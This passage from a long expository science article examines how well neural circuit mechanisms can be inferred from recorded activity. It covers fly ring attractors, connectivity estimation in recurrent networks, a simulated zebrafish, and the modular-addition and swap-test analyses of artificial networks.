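The ellipsoid body has only 16 wedges, and theorists had generally assumed that a ring attractor needs many neurons. In a small ring, the bump should be more stable at some positions than at others. It would drift to one of these positions whenever the fly stood still, stay there during slow turns, and speed up and slow down during fast ones. Noorman and colleagues looked for these signs in flies walking in darkness. They found no preferred resting positions, and in several flies the bump followed slow and fast turns equally well at every position.

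They then showed mathematically that a small ring can work this well. Only a few neighbouring neurons are above threshold at any moment. If the bump moves slightly to one side, the active neurons on that side become a little more active and those on the other side a little less. The change feeds back through the ring multiplied by a factor

$$g = \frac{J_E}{N}\sum_k \sin^2\varphi_k$$

where the sum includes only the active neurons and φ<sub>k</sub> is the angle between neuron *k* and the middle of the active group. If *g* is less than 1, the change dies away and the bump slides back. If *g* is greater than 1, the change grows and the bump runs on. If *g* is exactly 1, the bump stays where it is. For a ring of six neurons, this happens at three values of *J*<sub>E</sub>.

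| Active neurons | Angles from the middle | Sum of sin² | *J*<sub>E</sub> that makes *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±30° | 0.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 0°, ±60° | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | ±30°, ±90° | 2.5 | 2.4 |

With *J*<sub>E</sub> at 3, *g* is 0.75 when three neurons are active and 1.25 when four are. The bump slides away from positions where four neurons are active and settles where three are, so the ring can hold only six headings, 60° apart. With *J*<sub>E</sub> at 4, three neurons are active at every heading, and as the bump moves, one neuron drops out exactly when another joins on the far side. The ring then has no dips. In this type of model, four neurons are enough to make a ring without dips.

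The permitted error in a given value of *J*<sub>E</sub> and the resistance to noise both grow in proportion to the number of neurons, so a smaller ring has to match one of these values more precisely. Noorman and colleagues don't know whether the fly relies on such fine tuning. The real bump drifted less than their model predicted, and they suggest that properties of the individual neurons may help to keep it in place. Kim and colleagues had shown that such properties can't fully explain the bump's persistence, but the properties could still contribute to it.

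### Guessing connections from correlated activity

Experimenters who had to work out the fly's wiring from recordings of its neurons alone would probably start with correlations. If one neuron excites another, their activity should rise and fall together, so a strong correlation might indicate a connection.

A correlation between two neurons might not mean that they are connected. Suppose neuron A drives neurons B and C, which have no connection with each other. If A's activity has a variance of 1, and B and C each equal A plus independent noise with a variance of 1, the correlation between B and C is 0.5, purely because of their common input. If instead A drives B and B drives C, then A and C are correlated through this indirect path, although no synapse joins them.

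A better estimator fits a model that predicts each neuron from all the others together. In the common-input example, once the model uses A to predict B, adding C doesn't improve the prediction because only independent noise is left, so the fitted model correctly has no connection between B and C. Statisticians say A has explained away the correlation between B and C.

Correcting for a neuron that drives two others requires a recording of that neuron. *Differential Covariance* (2017) tested several estimators on a simulated network, using recordings from 50 of its neurons. Plain correlation gave false connections between neighbours with a common input. The precision matrix, which corrects each correlation for the other recorded neurons, also gave false connections, as did a version designed to allow for unrecorded neurons.

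Recording every neuron may not be enough either, because the estimator's model can be wrong about how neurons respond. Suppose A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. B and C each have a threshold, and on average produce 1 when A is 2 and 0 otherwise. An estimator that assumes a linear relationship fits the best straight line to these responses.

| Activity of A | Average activity of B and of C | Best straight-line prediction | Left over |
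|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | +0.17 |

B and C have the same errors at the same times, so each still helps predict the other after the model has used A, and the estimator reports a connection between them. A longer recording only increases the statistical confidence in this false connection, because the errors come from the shape of the line.

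### When the network is strongly recurrent

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed how serious this problem can become. They simulated rings of neurons with local excitation and broader inhibition, and used a single number to scale the strength of all the connections. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the network mostly passes on its input when the connections are weak, as a sensory circuit might. With medium connections it amplifies the input, and with strong ones it forms patterns of its own and can serve as a memory.

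Das and Fiete knew the true connections, so they could check the estimates. When connections were strong, the estimates included connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. Sophisticated methods produced this error even with unlimited data from every cell, whenever their model differed from the network's real dynamics. Any model of a real brain, including one fitted to recordings of a whole population, will differ from the brain in some way.

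Strong recurrence makes the problem worse because so much of the activity is shared. When a bump forms, nearby neurons become active together whether or not they are directly connected. The network also produces few activity patterns that would help distinguish its connections. The estimator in *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) worked on weakly coupled networks, but not on a simulated network of 50 neurons in which some strongly drove the rest. Many of those neurons fired in near-synchrony, and estimates from ten minutes of simulated imaging did not match the true connections, even the weak ones. Unrecorded activity also causes errors, and *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* found that these too grow with the strength of the coupling.

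The fly's compass is a poor candidate for such methods, because it holds a bump of activity in darkness through its own recurrent connections. Recordings may not even show how much of the activity comes from recurrence. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model to recordings from the motor cortex and found that a network without recurrent connections could match the average activity about as well as a strongly recurrent one, if its external inputs were adjusted to compensate. The equivalent explanation for the fly would be that a changing input moves the bump around a ring that has no memory. Kim and colleagues could argue against this because their artificial bump persisted where they had placed it.

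As a remedy, Das and Fiete suggest disturbing the network, by injecting strong noise or pushing the activity far from any state in which it would settle, and recording what happens next. The neurons then show combinations of activity that the circuit normally suppresses. With enough of these data, even a simple correlation analysis could give better estimates than a sophisticated analysis of undisturbed activity.

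Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, are more optimistic about recordings of undisturbed activity. They use the fact that a signal loses its fast components each time it passes through a synapse and a neuron. For two neurons *i* and *j* in a large network, at high frequencies,

$$C_{ij} \approx V_{ij}C_{jj} + V_{ji}^{*}C_{ii}$$

where *C*<sub>ij</sub> measures how strongly the two neurons vary together at a given frequency, *C*<sub>ii</sub> and *C*<sub>jj</sub> measure how much each varies, and *V*<sub>ij</sub> is the direct effect of *j* on *i*. (The asterisk reverses a time lag.) The formula contains no indirect paths because they fade faster. In one standard model neuron, a tenfold rise in frequency weakens the trace of a direct connection about 32-fold and the trace of a common input about 1,000-fold. At high enough frequencies, then,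 the correlation between B and C practically vanishes, while the one between A and B remains visible.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested this on 200 neurons from a simulated network of 1,000, using 5.6 hours of activity, and recovered effective connections without recording the other 800. Their method depends on precise spike times and used frequencies up to 500 cycles per second, far beyond what calcium imaging can follow. Their derivation also excludes networks whose neurons change their activity together in large nonlinear patterns, which seems to include a ring attractor with a bump. They speculate that the method may still work if those patterns are slow enough. The fly's bump does move slowly, so electrical recordings of its compass neurons would be a good test, and the connectome could be used to check the result.

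*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (2025) introduces an estimator that adds extra units to stand in for unrecorded neurons, and applies it to simulated ring attractors and to recordings of head-direction cells in mice. The researchers can check the estimated connections in the simulated rings because they know the true ones. They can't yet do this for mice because, according to Noorman and colleagues, nobody has been able to measure how the head-direction cells of mammals connect to each other, as has been done in the fly.

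## The simulated zebrafish: accurate prediction from the wrong connections

Neuroscientists who can't check a model's connections often judge it by its predictions. If a model fitted to one stretch of neural activity also predicts the next, they take this as evidence that it works like the real circuit. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested that inference on a simulated zebrafish whose connections were all known.

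### A fish with known wiring

The simulator, simZFish, models a zebrafish larva four millimetres long, with a jointed body, cameras for eyes, and a nervous system based on studies of real larvae. When stripes drift past, the simulated fish turns and swims with them, as real larvae do to hold their position.

The models had to predict 36 units in its brain. Eight early units receive motion signals from the eyes, 24 late units combine these signals, and four command units control how vigorously the fish swims and which way it turns. At each millisecond *t*, an early unit with activity *e* and visual drive *s* follows the rule

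$$e_t = (1-\alpha)e_{t-1} + \alpha s_t$$

where α is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 during a swim. A resting unit therefore closes one per cent of the gap between its activity and its drive every millisecond. A late unit has no memory. Its activity depends only on a weighted sum of the early units' activity at the same moment, passed through an S-shaped function (four late units also have a gate that needs two inputs at once). The command units smooth the output of the late units over about two seconds.

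Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 400,000 samples, a little under seven minutes of activity, while the fish watched four patterns of moving stripes. The stripes moved outwards for both eyes, inwards for both, inwards for the left eye and outwards for the right, or the reverse. Three patterns supplied the data for fitting the models, choosing between them and running an ordinary test. The fourth tested whether a model could predict activity during a stimulus that was not used to fit or choose it. Each model predicted activity 256 milliseconds ahead by repeatedly taking its own output as input. Its score was the average absolute error, with activity measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

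### Why the true circuit failed without its input

When the researchers set the true circuit's visual input to zero, it predicted worse than a rule that repeats the last recorded value, even though the true circuit should predict best in any such comparison.

The equation for an early unit explains this. Suppose that steady stripes hold a resting unit at 0.8. If *s* becomes zero, the unit loses one per cent of its activity every millisecond, so the circuit predicts 0.29 after 100 milliseconds and 0.06 after 256. The real unit still receives input from the stripes, so it stays at 0.8, as the repeating rule predicts. When the researchers restored the visual drive, the true circuit's error fell to the computer's rounding error.

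Lueckmann and colleagues call the true circuit practically non-identifiable without sensory input, meaning that anyone who ranked models by error would reject it. The result depends on what replaces the missing input. Setting the input to zero is equivalent to showing the circuit a motionless world, and the circuit correctly produces the activity that such a world would cause. A model with the right connections and a better guess about the stripes would have predicted more accurately. But the same problem arises in benchmarks where models must predict future activity from past activity alone. Lueckmann and colleagues count among these their own earlier benchmark, ZAPBench, which uses whole-brain recordings from a real larva.

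### Programs written by a language model

For the main experiment, every model received the visual drive and a signal showing whether the fish was swimming. An automated search designed the models, starting with a program that predicted no change. At each step, the search picked an existing program, favouring those with low error and those it had seldom revised. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the code, and the search then trained the new program and scored it on the three familiar patterns. Each search could produce up to 500 programs.

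The researchers ran the search twice, once with no information about the wiring and once with hints about which units connect to which.

| | Best model without hints | Median of top 50 without hints | Best model with hints | Median of top 50 with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Error on the held-out pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00833 | 0.00027 | 0.00030 |
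| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 7.58 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Impulse-response error at rest | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Impulse-response error while swimming | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

On familiar patterns, the best model without hints beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten. On the held-out pattern, its average error was 14 per cent of the full range of activity. The model missed most of the influence of the early units on the late ones, and it included recurrent connections among the late units that don't exist in the fish.

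Its code suggests how this happened. The program calculates each unit's next value by blending the previous value with a target, and before training the previous value makes up about 95 per cent of the blend. That suits the early and command units, which carry their activity forward. The late units don't, but their activity changes so little in a millisecond that the previous value still predicts the next one very well.

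The recordings contain little evidence against this shortcut. The early units determine the late ones at every moment, so a late unit's past activity mostly repeats information that the early units already carry. As with machine B and its copied bit, an experimenter has to make the two signals differ to tell which one drives the next step.

### Measuring the wrong connections

Lueckmann and colleagues did this by computer. To measure connectivity, they calculated how a tiny change in each unit would alter every unit's value one step later. This gives a 36-by-36 table of sensitivities, *J*, with one entry for each possible influence. They set the visual drive and the swimming signal to zero, and averaged the table over 11 states in which all units had the same activity, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The connectivity error combines the differences from the true table:

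$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(J_{ij}^{\text{model}} - J_{ij}^{\text{true}}\right)^2}$$

If a model were perfect except that each of the 24 late units copied its own previous value at full strength, its error would be √24, or about 4.9. The best model without hints had an error of 8.33, so false memory in the late units could account for a good part of it. With hints, the lowest error was 0.26, more than 30 times lower.

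The impulse-response error measures how differently activity dies away in the model and the circuit. The researchers started both from 37 artificial states, 36 with one unit fully active and one with all of them fully active. They let both run for 256 steps without visual drive, once with the fish at rest and once with it swimming, and averaged the absolute difference between them. Activity in the best model without hints oscillated, while activity in the true circuit decayed. The hints reduced this error more than fivefold.

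Anyone who knows a mechanism should be able to predict what happens when an experimenter forces a part of it into an unusual state. That makes these tests fair, even though a fish watching stripes probably never has 36 equally active units and the models had no data about such states. A model that fails them may still be useful for forecasting.

Lueckmann and colleagues recommend judging models mainly by their predictions for new kinds of stimulus, but the medians in the table give some reason for caution. A typical model from the search without hints had an error of 0.008 on the held-out pattern, about a seventeenth of the winner's, yet its connectivity error was nearly as large as the winner's. Testing on one new pattern showed that something was wrong with the winner, but it would have given a much weaker warning about the other models.

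### What the hints gave away

The hints contained a 24-by-8 true-or-false table of which early units connect to which late ones. The table didn't show whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory, or how strong it was, but the best model with hints recovered both the signs and the relative strengths.

The instructions to the language model stated that the late units depend on the early units' new activity and not on their own past, so the model didn't discover this absence of memory. The instructions also divided the 36 units into their three groups and specified which visual signal drives each early unit. The search without hints had to find all of this. Part of the 30-fold improvement therefore comes from ruling out the mistake that search made. A third search, given only the information that the late units have no recurrent connections, would show how large that part is.

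A real connectome would also show where connections are missing, so the hint about recurrence is fair. The other conditions are harder to reproduce in an animal. The models had data from all 36 units, and there was essentially no noise, because the circuit's only random event, the start of each swim, was one of their inputs. Lueckmann and colleagues list partial observation and noisier data as problems for future work. They expect a synapse-by-synapse connectome of the larva recorded for ZAPBench, which would let them try the approach on a real brain.

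### Scores that compare models with brains

Vision researchers already use good prediction as evidence about architecture. Brain-Score, for example, ranks artificial networks by how well their internal activity predicts recordings from monkeys looking at pictures. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether such a ranking would identify the right network if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and tried to work out its design from its activity.

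They used two common scores. The regression score predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units and measures the correlation between predicted and true responses. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two sets of responses as wholes:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert}$$

*X* holds the candidate's responses and *Y* holds the target's, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Both scores are designed to ignore some differences. Suppose the target has two units with activities *u* and *v*, and the candidate's two units carry *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Weighted sums of the candidate's activities recover *u* and *v* exactly, and CKA is also 1, although no unit in one network matches any unit in the other.

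Han and colleagues used six architectures. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, and one, CORnet-S, had recurrent connections. The other two were a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly, and a network called MLP-Mixer. Each architecture took a turn as the target, and the candidates usually included a second copy of it from a different random start. The test used 3,000 units from each target layer and 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, with no noise.

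For most layers, the correct architecture had the highest regression score, but for several layers in three of the targets, a wrong one did. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, matched the recurrent CORnet-S best. A neuroscientist with only these scores would have concluded that the system was recurrent. According to Han and colleagues, researchers have argued for recurrent connections in the visual cortex partly because recurrent networks predict its neurons better.

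CKA ranked the correct architecture first every time, though some rivals came close. The margin grew when all the target units were available. Natural pictures and synthetic objects distinguished the candidates better than the texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for the earliest visual areas.

Scientists usually don't expect any candidate to be an exact match, so Han and colleagues also removed the correct architecture and tested whether the scores could identify its family. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three new targets. CKA showed no significant difference between the families for seven layers of the convolutional ResNet34 and seven layers of a transformer. Regression showed none for six of the ResNet34 layers and one of the transformer layers.

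The scores may also be close to the maximum possible. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, but this doesn't show that the cortex is built like AlexNet. Han and colleagues recommend testing anatomy directly and using pictures chosen to distinguish between particular designs, for example by checking whether two distant parts of a picture affect each other's processing.

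### Recording a few neurons out of many

Even 3,000 units is generous compared with a real experiment, which leaves most of the circuit unrecorded. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied how these gaps in the recording affect a fitted model. They built two artificial circuits that keep a running total of an input in different ways.

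One circuit was a line attractor, which is like the fly's ring except that its stable states lie along a line. One pattern of activity feeds back on itself just strongly enough to persist. The strength of this feedback is an eigenvalue, λ, and the pattern fades with time constant τ/(1 − λ), where τ is the time constant of a single neuron. If λ is 0.99, the pattern lasts 100 times as long as a neuron's own activity. The other circuit was a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its activity to the next. All its eigenvalues are zero, so no pattern sustains itself. The chain holds an input only while the signal travels along it, which takes about τ times the number of stages.

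Qian and colleagues fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to recordings from five per cent of the neurons in each circuit. It reproduced both recordings very well and represented both circuits as line attractors. A common sign of a line attractor is that the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the longest time constant and the next longest is above 1. Both models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next, even though the feedforward chain had no such slow pattern.

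A model with five variables can't contain a chain of a hundred stages, so it can produce a long memory only through strong feedback. Qian and colleagues also proved a version of this for chains driven by noise. If an observer records a few neighbouring neurons of a very long chain, the fitted network approaches a short chain in which the neuron next to the hidden part excites itself, with its own recent activity substituting for the unrecorded input.

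The same method did recover the real line attractor, so finding a line attractor this way doesn't show which of the two circuits produced the data. Neuroscientists have proposed line attractors for functions as varied as decision making and aggression. Qian and colleagues think experimenters should test such proposals by disturbing the activity directly, as Kim and colleagues did in the fly.

Partial recordings look much better if prediction counts as understanding, a view that Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) explicitly adopt in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks From Many Partial Recordings*. They recorded random subsets of a hidden layer in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and fitted models that predicted the networks' outputs. Recording about 20 per cent of a layer was enough to predict the outputs nearly as well as recording the whole layer. This is useful for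 planning recordings, but they judged the models by the size of the prediction error, which couldn't have distinguished Qian and colleagues' two circuits.

Unrecorded neurons cause less error if the experimenter controls part of the activity. Suppose a hidden neuron *H* drives two recorded neurons, so that *A* = *H* + *L* and *B* = *H*, where *L* is the effect of random light pulses on *A*. A regression of *B* on *A* would find a false connection, because *H* drives both. But *L* is unrelated to *H*, so the experimenter can look at the light's effects alone. The light changes *A* but not *B*, which shows that *A* has no effect on *B*. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes combining this approach with the fly's wiring diagram to estimate how strongly neurons affect each other.

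*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a model fitted to a stimulated brain recovers the true hidden states, apart from a linear mixing and a shift. Such mixing doesn't change the eigenvalues of a linear circuit, so the model would distinguish a line attractor from a chain. But one condition is that noise-free observations would determine the complete hidden state, which isn't true when only five per cent of a long chain is recorded.

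The worm *C. elegans* is a favourable case because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have mapped their connections. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (Kinger, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) estimated directed influences from 21 recordings without using the map, then compared the results with it. Researchers can reliably identify 189 neurons in the head in such recordings, and Kinger and colleagues acknowledge that the missing ones still bias the estimates. Their model's validation error did not indicate how many connections it got right, so they chose its settings by how far the estimated influences exceeded those from data with the time order scrambled.

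### What a connectome leaves open

A complete wiring diagram would have prevented many of these errors, but it doesn't determine what a circuit does. For example, the diagram of a single neuron that excites itself shows the connection but not the neuron's gain, which is how strongly it responds to input. Activity fades with a time constant of 2τ if the total feedback is 0.5, and 100τ if it is 0.99. A short recording of the neuron would show which is right.

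Beiran and Litwin-Kumar developed a general theory of this problem in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They trained a student network to reproduce the activity of a teacher network with the same connections but different properties of neurons and synapses. The shared connectome was often not enough to determine the student's activity, even when both networks performed the same task.

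*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a conference abstract on the same theory, reports that once the student had recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recordings it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the number of neurons. If the student had to learn the connections too, its predictions for unrecorded neurons failed. A connectome therefore makes a partial recording far more informative, at least when the connectome has no errors and the model has the right kind of neuron.

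In the fly's visual system, knowledge of the task can replace recordings of neural activity. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the fly's measured wiring and trained its unknown parameters so that the network could detect motion. The activity of its neurons agreed with real measurements across 26 studies.

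The researchers removed parts of the model's information to see where this success came from. With the full connectome but random parameters, the network still predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, a property known for 32 cell types, but it was poor at predicting which direction of motion T4 and T5 cells, the fly's motion detectors, respond to. A network trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons, predicted neural activity poorly.

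The light and dark preferences are therefore good evidence that the wiring matters, but weak evidence for the trained parameters, since random parameters also produced them. The direction preferences are better evidence for the trained parameters, but other parameters might produce the same preferences, and nobody has measured the true values throughout the circuit. Lappalainen and colleagues offer their results as detailed hypotheses for experimenters to test, and show that the strategy is more likely to work in sparsely connected circuits.

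Predicting the effects of an intervention is a more direct test. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025), Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared ordinary recurrent networks with networks that had spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. They tested how well each predicted the effects of changing some neurons' activity with light. Some of the biological constraints improved the predictions, in simulated data and in recordings from living mice.

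## Networks trained on the same task: equal accuracy, different circuits

The best zebrafish model built without wiring hints predicted familiar activity almost perfectly, even though its connections were wrong. Similarly, artificial networks trained on the same task may all give the right answer every time and still work differently inside. Researchers have studied this closely with modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, in which counting returns to 0 at a fixed number called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, for example, 5 + 9 is 2.

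### Clock and Pizza

Networks that learn modular addition often store the numbers as points on a circle. Modulo 12, the number *n* sits at an angle of 30*n*°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adds numbers by adding their angles. For 5 + 9, the sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm.

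The network has only the coordinates of each point, (−0.87, 0.5) for 5 and (0, −1) for 9, so it adds the angles *x* and *y* with two formulas from trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

For 5 and 9, these formulas give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60°. The formulas multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which is awkward for ordinary layers of weighted sums and fixed functions. A transformer also has attention, which calculates from the inputs how much weight to give the information at each position, then multiplies the information by that weight. This provides the multiplication that Clock requires.

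Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, Pizza, in a transformer whose attention they had fixed so that it couldn't multiply one input by the other. Pizza averages the two points. The average of the points for 5 and 9 is (−0.43, −0.25), which is 0.5 from the centre in the direction 210°. Doubling the direction gives 420°, or 60° again. The doubling is needed because the average points either to half the sum of the angles or in the opposite direction, and both give the same result when doubled. A network can do all this approximately with weighted sums and absolute values, without multiplying the inputs.

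Both algorithms then give every candidate answer *c* a score and choose the highest. If *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30°, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Pizza also multiplies each score by the distance of the average from the centre. For 5 + 9, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 in Clock and 0.5 in Pizza, while the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87 and 0.43. Both methods give the same answer, but the margin in Pizza is half as large.

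### Why Pizza needs more than one circle

The Pizza algorithm's margin disappears when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10, so the average alone can't distinguish the two pairs.

A network can avoid this problem by placing the numbers on several circles with different steps, known as frequencies. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. Their Pizza network had three main circles, with steps of 17, 3 and 44 fifty-ninths of a turn. For two inputs that differ by 26, the average is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two. When the network adds up the scores from all three, the answer therefore depends mainly on those two circles.

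Modulo 12, more circles of the same kind would not be enough to add 1 and 7. On a circle with steps of 60°, 1 and 7 both sit at 60°, and doubling that angle gives 120°, the position of both 2 and 8. Every other step either puts 1 and 7 opposite each other or fails to separate 2 from 8. But Zhong and colleagues also found "accompanying" circles in their network, which would solve this case. A network using them would average the inputs on the 60° circle and take the answer from the point directly opposite that average on the original 30° circle. For 1 and 7, that point is 240°, the position of 8.

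### How to tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared the fixed-attention transformer with a standard one. Both had learned the task and both stored the numbers on circles.

| Test | Standard attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging each input | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Spread of correct-answer scores at a fixed difference between inputs, relative to all pairs | 0.85 | 0.17 |
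| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

The first test moves the stored point of one input slightly, then the other, and compares the effects on the scores. Pizza uses only the average of the two points, so the effects should match. In Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the effects should generally differ. They match in the fixed-attention network, which rules out Clock but doesn't show that the network uses Pizza, because any method that used only the average would give the same result.

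In Pizza, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs, so the second test is whether pairs with the same difference have similar scores. The third test is an intervention that leaves the network with a single circle. The fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at certain differences between the inputs, as Pizza predicts. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. After this intervention, Pizza's formula also explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, while Clock's explained about 75 per cent.

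An observer can tell the two networks apart by their scores, without looking inside either one, but not by their chosen answers alone. The networks are therefore functionally equivalent only if the output is defined as the answer rather than the full list of scores.

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from fixed to standard and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Many networks that learn the task may therefore use something other than Clock or Pizza, the best-understood solutions.

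### One abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that you can identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, to add 5 and 9 modulo 12, you can add them modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 4, which also gives 2. The answer is 2, because it is the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders.

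A circle with steps of 120° repeats every three numbers, so it shows the remainder after division by 3. A prime modulus such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows the answer down to one group, and the network chooses the number that belongs to all the groups. The researchers calculate that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts from trained networks fitted such a curve.

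In Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks with no attention, a simple wave described the activity of nearly every first-layer unit, and replacing the units with the fitted waves usually left the accuracy unchanged. With a modulus of 66, the networks used frequencies that divide 66 exactly more often than others, which suggests that they use true remainders when these are available. But in deeper transformers, describing the later layers also required a second type of wave.

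McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that both run breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, but store their data differently. The comparison seems right but incomplete. The abstract algorithm explains why both kinds of network learn several frequencies, but predicting that removing circles will make one kind fail on nearly opposite inputs requires knowing whether a network uses Clock or Pizza.

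Some of the crab circuits could count as one mechanism with different settings. Clock and Pizza differ by more than that, because Clock depends on attention that responds to the inputs, which the fixed-attention network doesn't have. Clock multiplies and Pizza averages, so they are different mechanisms at that level of detail. At a coarser level they are the same mechanism, because both combine partial answers from several circles.

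### Swapping activity between runs

Researchers can also compare networks without first working out an algorithm, by finding which parts carry a chosen piece of information. The standard test is an interchange intervention, or swap test. The experimenter runs a network on two inputs, a base and a donor. They then repeat the base run, but replace the activity of some parts with those parts' activity from the donor run and let the run continue. If those parts carry the information, the output should change to what the donor's information requires.

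In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this to 30 small recurrent networks trained on machine A's task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Suppose the base input begins 110 (an even number of 1s) and the donor input begins 100 (an odd number). The experimenter copies the values of some of the six hidden units from the donor run into the base run, then feeds the network 010. Without the swap, the network would answer "odd", because the full input has three 1s. If the copied units carry the running result, it answers "even" instead.

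He and colleagues tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of three-digit beginnings and endings. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. All 30 networks had 100 per cent accuracy, but the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The 90 per cent threshold is more lenient than it looks. The base and the donor have the same parity in half of the combinations, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50 per cent. A set could therefore pass by succeeding on just over 80 per cent of the combinations where the parity differs.

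In the same paper, He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and five models of the same design. The five share one training recipe and differ only in random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that isn't repeated. The donor sentence repeated the other name, so its correct answer was different. They swapped the outputs of attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer, at the last word of the sentence. Each model has 144 heads, and the table gives the best results for sets chosen from the 14 most influential.

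| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed to pass 90% | Heads needed to pass 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

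All six models choose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. GPT-2 small needs three heads to pass 90 per cent and the other five models need two, and this holds when all 144 heads are considered. The random seed may not be the reason for the difference, because OpenAI also trained GPT-2 small with a different recipe. The other five models differ only in seed, and they need either two or three heads to pass 95 per cent.

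Because the size is a whole number, it can exaggerate small differences. The best pairs in the models with seeds 343 and 777 succeed 90.5 and 95.6 per cent of the time, so the two models have different sizes at the stricter threshold of 95 per cent. In one of the five models, the size at that threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while the accuracy stayed above 97 per cent. GPT-2 small's best pair succeeds less than half the time, while every other model's best pair succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, so the use of whole numbers does not explain the gap between GPT-2 small and the rest.

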